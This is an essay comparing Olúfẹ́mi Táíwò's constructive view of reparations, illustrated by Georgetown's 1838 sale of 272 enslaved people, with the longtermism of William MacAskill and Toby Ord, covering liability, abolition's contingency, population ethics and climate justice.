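# Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò's constructive view of reparations compared with longtermism

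## The constructive view of reparations and the case of Georgetown University

Reparations are measures meant to repair a past wrong. They can include money, land, the return of stolen property or an apology. Most proposals concerning the transatlantic slave trade and European colonialism would have a particular government or institution compensate particular people. Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, a philosopher at Georgetown University in Washington, defended a broader "constructive view" in *Reconsidering Reparations* (Oxford University Press, January 2022). He argued that reparations consist in building a just world, and that those who inherited the advantages of slavery and colonialism should bear most of the burden. He wrote a new preface for the 2025 paperback from Haymarket Books.

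Longtermism, which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill defend, is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the key priority. Táíwò's book came out some months before MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, and its reviewers discussed it alongside John Rawls, Iris Marion Young and the philosophy of climate justice. He commented directly on longtermism later in 2022, in a newspaper article with Joshua Stein. Most of the comparison therefore rests on what his account implies.

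### Georgetown and global racial empire

In 1838 the Jesuits who ran Georgetown sold 272 enslaved people to save the school from insolvency. Táíwò (2022) pointed out in *The Constructive View of Reparations and Philosophical Frameworks of Global Justice* that the sale is part of the reason Georgetown still exists, and so part of the reason he has his job and can pay his bills. He is also Black, and his parents grew up in Nigeria as subjects of the British Empire, so he is hard to place in an account that divides people into those whom racism enriched and those whom it robbed. He said of the sale, "That's my story," when he told Jones in *How to Repair the Planet* that keeping Georgetown honest was not his only reason for writing about it.

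Táíwò treats the sale as one small part of a very large system, which he calls global racial empire. He compares the world economy to a web of aqueducts that carries advantages and disadvantages instead of water. European powers and their merchants built it between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, and its channels still determine who receives which, unless somebody rebuilds them. According to Blomfield's (2022) review, *Reconsidering Reparations, by Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò*, the idea of global racial empire draws on Charles Mills's work on global white supremacy and Cedric Robinson's on racial capitalism. In *Philosophy and Reparations* (2022), an interview with Lily Hu in Phenomenal World, Táíwò argues that European conquests produced the state system and the industrial revolution, and with them the present pattern of who has what. He makes this causal claim without holding that Europeans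 invented atrocity or that theirs was morally unique.

The pattern persists because advantages accumulate. Money from the sale kept Georgetown open, and the school has had almost two centuries since then to gather students, buildings, donors and prestige. In *Reconsidering Reparations with Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*, Táíwò told Wisehart that research capacity and competent state administration also accumulate, as do harms such as toxic waste. Formal equality has lasted only a few decades, a short time compared with the centuries of accumulation before it, and Táíwò's father is older than independent Nigeria. A single round of payments would change how much people have today but leave in place most of the ways that advantages and disadvantages build up.

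Táíwò rejects what he calls snapshot views of justice, which compare how much each party holds at one moment. He places himself closer to Robert Nozick, who judged holdings by how people came to have them, than to John Rawls, who began from the principles of an ideally just society, though his conclusions differ greatly from Nozick's. Haiti, for example, is poor partly because of what other governments did and still do there. In his view, a few donations through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, will not change that.

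A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worried that the aqueduct metaphor draws attention to the flow of goods and away from production, including who owns the infrastructure and on what terms people work it. This is a fair criticism of the metaphor but less so of the theory, because Táíwò says the empire operates through capitalism. He also told Jones that compensation alone fails because it does not change who has rights, protections and control over social life.

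Táíwò's remedy has to be as large as the system it addresses. He calls it worldmaking, a term from Adom Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire*, a history of anticolonial leaders who wanted more than national independence. They tried to change how the United Nations worked and demanded a New International Economic Order, a set of trading and financial rules less favourable to the former imperial powers. Táíwò wants a world without domination, in which everyone has the capabilities (what a person is actually able to do and be) needed to stay alive, hold economic power and act politically. Blomfield reads this as a global extension of Elizabeth Anderson's theory of democratic equality, which Anderson wrote for the citizens of one state.

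At Georgetown, the target fairly clearly implies that descendants of the 272 people sold should help decide what reparations look like, because the sale denied those people any say over their lives. Táíwò also wants universities to put public needs for knowledge ahead of private ones. His favourite illustration is a more radical proposal from the Republic of New Afrika, a Black separatist group that demanded money from the United States and asked it to give up its claim to five southern states. The group wanted the chance to negotiate over the land with Indigenous peoples, who had their own claim to it, rather than to receive it outright.

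### Harm, relationships and debts

Harm repair is the view that reparations should make people as well off as they would have been without the past wrong. To know what Georgetown owes a living descendant of one of the 272 people the Jesuits sold, we would have to compare her life with the life she would have had without the sale, and it is hard to say how that history would have gone. Táíwò gives the larger example of Citibank, which profited from American intervention in Haiti. France had already extracted an indemnity from the country, and other governments had damaged its economy by refusing to recognise it, so nobody can confidently isolate Citibank's contribution to the harm.

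Even with better records, harm repair would face the non-identity problem, which is that an event cannot leave people worse off if they would never have existed without it. The sale broke up households and moved people, which affected who met whom and when they had children. Without it, this particular descendant would almost certainly never have existed. Harm repair needs to compare how the descendant fares now with how they would have fared without the sale, but if they would not have existed, there is nothing to compare. According to Blomfield, Táíwò considers this reason enough to give up the approach.

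Defenders of harm repair can respond by drawing on *Reparations for White Supremacy?* (Page 2022), which distinguishes a harm from one episode of injustice from a "diachronic" harm, which a group suffers through repeated injustice continuing into the present. Many wrongs in such a series are done to people who are already alive and whose existence does not depend on those wrongs. A claim that runs from slavery through segregation to current policy is thus much less exposed to the non-identity problem than a claim based on the 1838 sale alone. This response does not answer Táíwò's other objection, that if the system that produced the harm continues, it will produce more harm that also needs compensation.

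Relationship repair, the view that reparations should restore moral relations between wronged groups and those who wronged them, doesn't require such a calculation. A university can apologise to descendants without working out what they lost because of the sale. Táíwò sees merit in the view and doesn't object to apologies or truth commissions. He worries that governments can treat an apology, a memorial or a scholarship programme as a one-off and later reverse it, a point he makes most directly in *Reconsidering Reparations*, a short summary of the book for a law blog. Relations may improve for a while within institutions that continue to impoverish one of the parties.

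The idea of an inherited debt looks stronger, especially in Georgetown's case. The university has existed continuously since the sale, so if it incurred a debt in 1838 and never paid, it still owes that debt, whoever now works there. Blomfield reports that Táíwò's main complaint is that the debt model can handle only a simple division between debtors and creditors, but she is not persuaded that the division has to be so simple. People belong to several collectives at once, so Táíwò could, without contradiction, belong to a people with a claim and to a university with a debt. Her reply seems right about Georgetown. The debt model works less well for the rest of the aqueducts, where advantage has passed through so many hands that no bill of sale identifies the debtors and creditors. Táíwò gives the rival theories about twenty pages and does not present his criticisms as decisive.

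### Who should pay

Táíwò replaces fault with liability, a duty to bear a cost regardless of fault. His model is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, an American case in which a shipowner kept a vessel tied to a dock during a storm. The ship damaged the dock, and the owner had to pay despite having done nothing blameworthy. By analogy, we can ask who should pay to build a just world without first settling who is guilty of the unjust one. Táíwò told Jones that the largest shares of the cost belong to multinational companies, especially those based in the Global North; to the countries of the Global North, especially the colonising West; and, within those countries, to racially advantaged households with high incomes.

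The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer agrees that individual fault is the wrong basis for addressing injustices of this size but thinks the legal analogy fails. Strict liability normally requires causation, and in *Vincent* the shipowner's vessel did damage the dock, whereas people who now enjoy the proceeds of empire did not cause it. The reviewer recommends beneficiary responsibility instead, on which people owe something because their privileges result from earlier injustice, whether or not they knew of it or could have prevented it. Táíwò could answer that *Vincent* is partly about benefit too, since the owner saved a ship by letting it damage someone else's dock. But the owner chose to stay moored, while people do not choose to inherit the benefits of past injustice. Táíwò could accept the amendment with little change to his view, because he already says that what matters is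 how far the legacies of slavery and colonialism have benefited or harmed us. It would also give him a reason for the duty, whereas the analogy gives him only a precedent.

It does not tell anyone how large a share to pay. Suppose a project costs 100 and three countries might fund it: a former colonial power, a rich former colony and a poor one. Suppose they now have 50, 40 and 10 units of advantage, and historians could trace 30 of the first country's units to empire, 10 of the second's and none of the third's.

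| Rule for dividing a cost of 100 (invented figures) | Former colonial power | Rich former colony | Poor former colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited debt | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Present advantage | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Advantage traceable to empire | 75 | 25 | 0 |

The colonial power pays the most under all three rules, but the rich former colony's share varies widely. The last row also depends heavily on the estimate of how much of the rich colony's advantage derives from empire. If none does, the colonial power pays everything, as it would under inherited debt. If all 40 units do, the rich colony pays about 57 and the colonial power about 43, which few supporters of reparations would accept.

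Blomfield raises this difficulty with the examples of Singapore, Ireland and Qatar, which are all wealthy by income per head. It is unclear how much of that wealth came through global racial empire and how much came in spite of it. Táíwò cannot settle this by imagining a world without empire, because he rejected harm repair for relying on that comparison. Tracing actual advantages through centuries of trade, policy and luck looks hopeless. Present advantage is easier to measure, but later wrongs, successful resistance and geology have also shaped it.

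Táíwò's best reply comes from the Citibank example. He would ask what it would take to put Haiti on a path to self-determination and what part of that the bank should fund, rather than exactly how much the bank gained from Haiti. This makes the total easier to estimate, since it depends on things like sea level and the price of housing, but setting the bank's share still requires a rule. One can say in his defence that political actors rarely wait for exact shares. A rough ranking is also enough to show that Britain should pay more than Jamaica, though not to decide how much Singapore should pay.

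The gap matters because Táíwò's answer to another of Blomfield's objections depends on filling it. Blomfield objects that we ought to build a just world whatever happened in the past, so calling that project reparations seems to add nothing. Táíwò replies that reparations share their goal with every other theory of social justice but differ in that history is used to decide who pays. This is the difference between the second and third rows of the table. If he falls back on present advantage because nobody can calculate the third row, the two rows become the same and reparations look like a tax on the well-off. His reply therefore works only to the extent that traceable advantage can be estimated, at least roughly. Blomfield also finds it puzzling that repair should demand a fully just world when the world before empire was not just either. Táíwò can say that the wrong was a system and that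 only another system can replace it, but this supports only a world without empire's channels, which might still be unjust in other ways.

Jennifer Page, a political philosopher, would keep the idea of fault that Táíwò sets aside. She highly recommended his book in a review, but in her 2022 article she argues that reparative justice differs from other kinds of justice because it involves taking responsibility for wrongdoing. She contrasts this with strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' acts without being morally responsible. Borrowing an example from Mills, she notes that giving someone twenty dollars out of pity is a different act from repaying them a twenty-dollar loan, though they end up with the same sum. She develops the case against the American government in her forthcoming book, *Calling State Power to Account* (2027), whose introduction is titled "Recoupling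 Reparations and Blame After the Structural Turn."

Táíwò thinks blame is "not built" for politics on a planetary scale over hundreds of years, and that is hard to deny for global racial empire as a whole. Page's government is a smaller target, which has existed throughout and passed or enforced many of the measures in question. Georgetown is smaller still, and the institution that would pay is the one that made the sale. So blame works rather well in Táíwò's most personal example. The two accounts can be combined, with institutions answering for what they did and liability covering the much larger remainder. Táíwò leaves room for this when he says that a global view does not absolve nation-states. But liability alone would let Georgetown pay its share without admitting that it did wrong.

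### The fit with official demands

Táíwò holds that a theory of reparations should fit what activists say and do, and he cites the reparations commission of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a bloc of Caribbean states. According to INOSAAR's *CARICOM Reparations Commission*, the commission unveiled a ten-point plan on 10 March 2014 that included a formal apology, repatriation, public health, technology transfer and debt cancellation. Several of these points would change institutions, as the constructive view recommends. But the CARICOM Reparations Commission's *Ten Point Action Plan* addresses European governments, names victims and their descendants as the claimants, and treats a sincere apology as a precondition of healing. The commission wanted those who had harmed the region to repair it, and did not ask anyone to make the world fully just. Blomfield concluded that the idea of an inherited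 debt might capture such demands better than Táíwò's theory does.

CARICOM's heads of government approved a revised reparations plan in July 2026. *It's not just about the money* (Nelson, 2026) reports that the plan still begins with an apology, on the ground that statements of regret do not acknowledge responsibility, and ends with debt relief and financial compensation. In *CARICOM Reparation claims*, a column in Jamaica's *Gleaner*, Morgan (2026) objected that the plan excuses Jamaica's own leaders for more than sixty years of disappointing development. She also asked how Britain could cancel debts that Jamaica owes mostly to multilateral lenders and to China. The constructive view handles this question better than a view of reparations as a simple debt, because Táíwò counts the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank among those who should contribute, but it does not obviously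 resolve the question of the debts owed to China.

African governments have taken a similar direction, with more emphasis on law. In February 2025 the African Union decided to class the enslavement, deportation and colonisation of Africans as genocide as well as crimes against humanity, and it has declared 2026 to 2035 a decade of reparations. On 25 March 2026 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, led by Ghana, that describes the trafficking and enslavement of Africans as the gravest crime against humanity. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, gives the vote as 123 to 3 with 52 abstentions, including every member of the European Union.

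Governments and campaigners then met in Accra in June for the High-Level Consultative Conference and adopted *The Accra Next Steps Commitments on Reparatory Justice* (2026). Much of it resembles a programme of worldmaking. The signatories reject the present economic order as unequal and want to reform the Security Council, the international financial institutions, tax rules and credit ratings. They ask for debt relief, climate finance and wider access to technologies such as artificial intelligence, and they say that reparations should benefit future generations as well as people alive today.

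The claimed fit holds for much of what these governments want done, but only in part for why they think others must pay. They call for "full, formal and unconditional apologies" from states and institutions that took part in the trade, and they describe compensation as an existing obligation under international law, arising from the violation of its most basic norms. A duty of that sort falls on those who did the wrong, as in the first row of the table, so a rich former colony would owe nothing. Ghana's president, John Mahama, came closer to Táíwò's view when he told delegates that history asks us to inherit responsibility and not guilt, as reported in allAfrica's *'United Front' On Slavery Reparations After Historic Summit in Ghana* (2026).

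A practical argument still supports Táíwò's grounds for reparations. In 2022 Britain rejected any duty to make reparation, partly because slavery and colonialism had been lawful at the time. *Reparations And Decolonization* (Saito, 2026) reviews an article by the legal scholar Tendayi Achiume, who concludes that rules written by colonial powers cannot be expected to redress what those rules permitted. Achiume proposes "anti-colonial worldmaking" in terms very close to Táíwò's. A liability that does not depend on illegality avoids Britain's defence, but it also gives up the admission of wrongdoing that CARICOM has put first since 2014.

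The Accra signatories left the method of compensation to later work and promised only further talks on a global reparations fund. Africa Confidential's *African and Caribbean states adopt reparations framework as Macron edges toward engagement* noted that the former colonial powers had made no financial commitment. By early November 2026 Britain had signalled that it was ready to discuss an official apology. Ghana welcomed the dialogue, and allAfrica's headline reports Mahama's position as *Apology Without Reparatory Justice Not Enough* (2026).

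## Obligations to future generations and the abolition of slavery

Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. MacAskill and Táíwò both treat abolition as evidence that deliberate action can change the world for centuries. Táíwò's argument depends only on abolition having happened, while MacAskill's also depends on it not having been inevitable.

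### The longtermist argument

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) rests on three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. To illustrate the first, he imagines a hiker who breaks a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the shards, it hardly matters whether this happens next week or in a century. To illustrate the second, he supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species, at its present population. Eighty trillion people would then be yet to live, ten thousand for each person alive today. He allows that we may owe more to our families and to people who have benefited us, and claims only that future people matter significantly.

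MacAskill defends weak longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key priority. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, objects that this does not follow from the premises that future people count, that there could be many of them and that we can improve their lives. The same premises hold for philosophers, yet nobody infers that helping philosophers is a key priority. The argument also needs a comparison with the other things we could do. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill make one in their defence of strong longtermism in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). They argue that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. To get from this claim about which outcomes are better to a duty, they add that when the stakes are this high and the sacrifice is modest, we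 ought to choose something near the best.

Much of the longtermist literature concerns existential risk. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk of such a catastrophe. Extinction, a permanent dystopia and a permanent collapse of civilisation would all qualify as existential catastrophes. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. The second war kills only slightly more people, but Ord considers it far worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

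Expected value quantifies the difference. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can fund one of two projects. The first will certainly save 10,000 people. The second's only effect is to lower the chance of extinction this century by one in a million. The table shows the second project's expected value under three assumptions about whose lives are at stake.

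| Who is at stake (invented figures, except MacAskill's 80 trillion) | Number of people | Expected lives from the second project |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone over the next million years | 80 trillion | 80 million |
| Everyone to come, if each century carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction | about 80 billion | about 80,000 |
| Only people alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |

In the first row, the second project is worth 8,000 times as much as the certain rescue, and it would still be worth more if it lowered the risk by only one in a billion. This result depends heavily on later centuries being safe. In the second row the danger continues, so humanity can expect only about ten more centuries, and surviving this one is worth a thousandth as much. David Thorstad, who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, has pressed this point against longtermists who think existential risk is high. In the third row,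 the donor should choose the rescue.

MacAskill has since moved some of the emphasis away from survival. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, he treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the future would achieve 10 per cent of what it could, its expected value is 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise that to 10 per cent, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16 per cent. This concern with quality brings him closer to Táíwò, who would not count the mere survival of global racial empire as a success. But MacAskill measures the shortfall against the best future we could feasibly reach, and a world without domination could satisfy Táíwò while still falling far short of that.

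### Whether abolition might not have happened

MacAskill brings in abolition when discussing the third premise, that we can make future lives go better. He assesses the long-term value of an action by multiplying three factors. Significance is how much better the resulting state makes the world while it lasts. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the state would not have existed without the action.

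Abolition is clearly significant. MacAskill cites an estimate that about three in four people in the late eighteenth century lived under some form of forced labour, and fewer than one in a hundred do today. The persistence of abolition is less certain, because slavery had almost disappeared from England and France by the end of the twelfth century, but both countries later traded slaves on a massive scale.

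Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill's argument for the contingency of abolition relies on the historian Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006). In 1944 Eric Williams, a historian and later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy stayed profitable well into the nineteenth century, so falling profits cannot explain abolition. Brown argued that the American Revolution turned slavery into a live political issue and left Britons unusually willing to reform their empire. Several groups then took up the cause for their own reasons. Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and Quakers wanted a firmer identity as a denomination. MacAskill concludes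 that this was a "moment of plasticity", in which different choices could have left slavery in place.

Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, whereas MacAskill stresses the contingency of activists' choices. Longtermism requires more than either kind of contingency. Brown's evidence shows that the British movement might not have begun when it did, but it leaves open whether some other movement would have ended slavery later. Plant thinks one would have, since in other struggles for rights many people reached the same ideas at around the same time. He is willing to suppose, generously, that the early abolitionists brought the end of slavery forward by 300 years. On that assumption, if a world without slavery lasts a million years, they can take credit for 0.03 per cent of it.

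MacAskill's best answer is value lock-in. Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* describes this as a point after which the values that control actions stop changing. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes this comparison before questioning the theory behind it. If values had been locked in at some point during those 300 years, slavery could have become permanent, and the abolitionists' contribution would be enormous. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence could let whoever controls it fix their values indefinitely. He would rather prevent lock-in altogether, but he hopes that any values we do lock in will be open-minded and exploratory.

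The lesson of abolition for the very long term thus depends on a claim about future technology that the history of abolition cannot support. Plant suspects special pleading, because people always think their own time is special, and he points out that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the hinge of history. The suspicion is reasonable, but a technology that could enforce one set of values would be new, so the fall of earlier regimes is weak evidence that values enforced this way would not last.

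Táíwò's use of the example still works, because he claims only that the abolitionists spared many generations from slavery. That is true even if slavery would have ended by 2100 without them.

### Acting as an ancestor

In the last chapter of *Reconsidering Reparations*, Táíwò urges readers to act like ancestors. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Assuming the Perspective of the Ancestor* that Táíwò draws there on his Yoruba inheritance, though Táíwò told Wisehart that anyone can adopt this perspective. His example is a traditional soy sauce maker whose barrels are made from trees that a grandfather and his neighbour planted about a century ago. The planters had no accurate forecast of the twenty-first century, but they had faith that later people would be able to respond to what they had done, and they knew that those people's options would depend on what they inherited.

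The book returns several times to the Malê revolt, an uprising of enslaved Africans in the Brazilian city of Salvador. In *Reconsidering the Future*, Cohen recounts how Táíwò begins the story in the sixteenth century, when Portuguese colonists arrived and began to import Hausa and Yoruba captives. Cultures of resistance grew over the following centuries, and news of Haiti's revolution spread. The Malê revolt broke out in 1835 and failed. Táíwò holds that it and other rebellions built up into a wave that Brazil's rulers could not resist, and Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, 53 years after the revolt. It is hard to test how much any single revolt contributed, and Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery. But Táíwò needs only the weaker claim that resistance over generations helped to end slavery there.

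Schwartz asked him whether this outlook felt like hope. He replied that part of him looks at the odds as a gambler would and gets depressed, but that "this is not a horse race", because he is taking part in the event, not just commenting on it. People who organise are trying to become one of the reasons the world turns out as it does. He also said, "Things can change on a planetary scale because they have," and pointed to Haiti's revolution, the revolts in Brazil, the general strike of enslaved people that broke the Confederacy, and the end of the empire his parents were born into.

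So poor odds of victory are not in themselves a reason to stay out of a struggle. If everyone in Salvador had been willing to join only a revolt that was likely to win, there would have been no wave of revolts. Táíwò still thinks probability matters. He told Stephenson (2025), in *Thinking Like an Ancestor on a Burning Planet*, that every half degree of warming we prevent separates better from worse versions of the world, "at least probabilistically speaking". He seems to want us to focus more on how an action changes what later people will be able to do than on whether it will succeed completely.

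A longtermist could agree with much of this, since even a small chance of ending slavery permanently has a high expected value. But a longtermist should join the revolt only if no alternative would do more expected good, and Táíwò sets no such condition. Failed revolts also get people killed, including some who never chose to take part, so a revolt must be unjustified when its chance of success is too low, but Táíwò does not say how low that is.

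### Five points of comparison

| | Longtermism | Táíwò | Basis for Táíwò's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The welfare of future people | Our place in a struggle for justice that others began and others will continue | Stated |
| Whether numbers matter | Yes, and they largely drive the conclusion | Not in themselves, since justice is due to whoever exists | Inferred |
| Role of probability | It multiplies the value of each outcome | Long odds do not excuse inaction, but reducing likely harm matters | Partly stated |
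| Time horizon | A million years or more | Generations; he mentions victories 100, 200 or 300 years away | Stated |
| Non-identity problem | Compare whole worlds, not the fates of particular people | Ask whether whoever exists has what justice requires | Inferred |

Táíwò has discussed the non-identity problem mainly in connection with past injustice. He told Hu that it was a "jarring question" which philosophers treat as a substantial hurdle for reparations. The problem also arises for the future. Plant imagines that we enact a policy that causes Bob to be born instead of Angela. We have not made Angela worse off, because she never exists, and we have not made Bob better off than he would otherwise have been. So, contrary to MacAskill's third premise, we cannot, strictly speaking, make the lives of far-future people go better, but can only change which people will exist.

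MacAskill's answer is very close to the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by adding up the wellbeing of everyone in them. If Bob's life would be happier than Angela's, the world is better with Bob in it than with Angela, though it is not better for Bob. This solves the problem, but the total view also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers still consider it a reason to reject the view.

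Táíwò rejected harm repair because it relies on comparing how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared, so he cannot easily say that a hotter world harms people born in 2150 by leaving them worse off. He can instead ask whether they have the capabilities his just world requires and whether anyone dominates them, which we can tell without knowing what would have happened otherwise. His description of the ancestor perspective to Stephenson, as a way of relating ourselves to the rights and justified expectations of future people, supports this answer. Critics may ask how we can wrong someone by bringing about the only life they could have had, but slavery suggests a reply. A child born on a plantation to parents whom slave traders had brought together would not have existed without the trade, and she still had a right to be free.

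### Happy people who never exist

The eighty trillion people in the donor's calculation count for so much only if it is good to bring happy people into existence. Many people believe that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create additional people who would be happy. A couple who decide against having a child do not wrong the child they might have had. If the same holds for humanity as a whole, the donor should use the third row of the first table.

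One standard argument against this intuition supposes that a couple can have no child, a child with a good life, or a different child with a better life. If adding either child leaves the world exactly as good as adding none, the two outcomes with a child must be equally good, but the one with the better life is better. A defender can reply that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse without leaving it exactly as good, because some outcomes cannot be ranked so precisely. The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Plant cites, instead argues that our reason to make people happy is conditional on their existing, just as our reason to keep promises gives us no reason to make more of them. Plant complains that MacAskill called his own premises simple and uncontroversial, then dismissed this intuition quickly in a late chapter. This is a fair criticism of MacAskill's presentation, but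 it does not show that the intuition is correct.

Ord replies that almost anything capable of causing extinction could instead cause an unrecoverable collapse, in which people would still be born but would live badly. Even someone who sees no value in creating happy people has reason to prevent that. This reply justifies much of the longtermist's practical programme, but it does not defend the comparison between Parfit's two wars, where the whole difference lay in people who would never exist.

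A duty to secure capabilities for whoever exists is also conditional in Frick's sense, so Táíwò's view fits the intuition. A drawback is that he has no obvious objection to a generation that freely and painlessly chose to be the last. He could say that ancestors need descendants to finish their work, but the struggle is supposed to be for people's sake, so it would be odd to want people to exist in order to continue it.

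### Whether longtermism forgets the past

*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal Logos, argues that MacAskill treats history carelessly. He dismisses Williams, and the word "capitalism" appears in his book only in the title of Williams's book. He admires Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who staged guerrilla theatre to shame slave owners, but leaves out Lay's rejection of market values, which MacAskill's own source, the historian Marcus Rediker, considers central to Lay's abolitionism. The essay's criticism is sound on Lay but weaker on Williams, whose claim about profits did fail, although Wyman-McCarthy says that the part of his thesis about free-market ideas held up better.

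The same essay questions MacAskill's view that values today are still malleable, since one could as easily say that a single ideology dominates. Táíwò's history supports this doubt. If advantages have flowed along the same channels since the eighteenth century, something like lock-in has already occurred, and the people denied those advantages have been living with it.

A more serious form of the charge is that longtermists learn from slavery how to influence the future without asking what anyone still owes because of it. Ord's book contains the best material for a reply. He quotes Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, and argues that we can repay our ancestors only by passing on what they gave us, so extinction would betray them as well as our descendants. He also considers duties arising from past wrongs such as persecution,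 the theft of land and genocide, which humanity could no longer atone for if it went extinct.

Ord's argument shows that a longtermist can care about the past, and it comes surprisingly close to the ancestor perspective, but it only partly answers Táíwò. Ord writes as though humanity were a single agent responsible for its past wrongs, so those wrongs give everyone a reason to survive without giving anyone in particular a reason to make reparations. His argument is also compatible with delaying amends, since a longer future leaves more time to make them. Táíwò, by contrast, uses history to determine who should bear the burden of building a just world now. Ord concedes that differences in power and responsibility within humanity sometimes matter more than the perspective of humanity as a whole. He also says that he is most confident in the reasons that come from the present and the future,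 which suggests that his case would stand without those that come from the past.

### Choosing between good causes

The ancestor perspective is much less useful to someone with a limited budget. A foundation might have to choose between flood defences in Bangladesh, legal aid for tenants in Washington and a campaign against tax havens. Each would leave later people better placed to continue the struggle, but the advice to act like an ancestor gives the foundation no way to rank them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found the same problem in the book's practical proposals, which include cash transfers, international climate funds, the abolition of tax havens and community control of resources. They have no common strategic target, and some may conflict. For example, if working people had to fund the cash transfers, the policy could divide the broad movement that climate action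 needs.

Táíwò has since offered a partial remedy. He told Stephenson that we can advance in stages, and that the task now might be to prevent the worst version of the world, or to keep democratic institutions from failing so that the next generation can use them. This gives some priority to preventing losses that are hard to reverse, as longtermists recommend. Nothing he has said rules out going further and using expected value to choose between means while keeping justice as the end. But he would then need to say how much justice each project is likely to produce, and how a small gain for many people compares with a large gain for a few.

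Longtermists have a procedure for such choices, but in practice it resolves fewer of them than the arithmetic suggests. Plant observes that we already have reason to do what MacAskill recommends, such as preparing for pandemics and preventing wars. MacAskill accepts that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve our lives would have had little idea how. He recommends doing what seems broadly useful and learning more, which is roughly what the people who planted the barrel trees did.

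## Climate change as unjust distribution and as a risk to survival

Táíwò gives climate justice a high priority, though he offers no general ranking of good causes. He writes in *Reconsidering Reparations* that a "politically serious" reparations project must focus on climate justice. When Jones suggested that most readers would find this surprising in a book about reparations, Táíwò said it had surprised him too, because the climate was not his main concern when he began.

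### Why reparations depend on the climate

Táíwò told Jones that harm repair and relationship repair treat reparations as a duty that holds whether or not it is convenient, like the duty to keep a promise. He treats reparations as a practical project, closer to building a house, where the builder has to check that the ground will hold. If a former colonial power funded clinics and schools along a Caribbean coast and the sea destroyed them within thirty years, the power would have paid, but the world would be hardly more just than before.

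Táíwò also argues that global racial empire shapes who will lose most from climate change. In his summary of the book, he writes that the world's political and economic system distributes risk in the patterns that this empire developed. Unchecked warming would therefore compound inherited injustices and could overwhelm the victories already won. African Business' *What form should slavery and colonialism reparations take?* (2025) quotes his aim of a world that "ameliorates rather than compounds those injustices".

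Táíwò also expects warming to do political damage. He told Jones that mass displacement and frightened elites would probably cause a backlash, and that emergency politics without concern for justice would treat the least powerful as acceptable sacrifices. In a 2022 interview, he said that governments spend billions of dollars on police, borders and detention, and that once they have the means to repress people, repression becomes easier than solving social problems.

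This reasoning also applies to dangers other than climate change. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also destroy the clinics or kill everyone who uses them. Táíwò told Stephenson that a practical project has to contend with anything that prevents us from moving the world towards justice. So he has reason to care about some of the dangers that worry longtermists, even if he does not count future people as they do.

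Táíwò calls the connection between reparations and climate justice "largely contingent". Reparations require a just world, which happens to be impossible to build without dealing with the climate. Blomfield contrasts this with a view common among climate activists and some philosophers that colonialism is itself a significant part of the climate problem. If the planet were warming because the sun had grown brighter, Táíwò's practical argument would be unaffected, since clinics would still flood, but the rival view would lose much of its support.

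Elsewhere in the book, Táíwò says that climate justice and reparations "are the same project", which makes the link between them sound much less contingent. The two statements are compatible if he means that both problems have the same history and now need the same remedy, even though neither idea is part of the other. The difference matters mainly for who pays. On Táíwò's account, rich countries owe climate costs because of the advantages they inherited, whatever caused the warming, whereas if emissions are part of the colonial wrong, they owe them because of what they did.

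### Hurricane Katrina and the comparison of countries

When Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in August 2005, levees and floodwalls failed and water covered about four-fifths of the city. Black residents were more likely than white residents to live in the flooded areas, and many people had no car to leave in. Táíwò spends eight pages on the history that left the city's Black population so exposed, which Cohen describes as centuries of racial capitalism.

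Everyone in New Orleans faced the same storm, but where people lived and what they owned affected how much they lost. Táíwò also uses the city to show the limits of symbolic reparations. In a passage in Portside's *Reparations as a Construction Project*, he says that people will have to alter the levees or retreat from the water "with hands, feet, and shovels". But the history of racial inequality explains who lived behind the floodwalls better than it explains why the walls broke, which had a good deal to do with faulty engineering.

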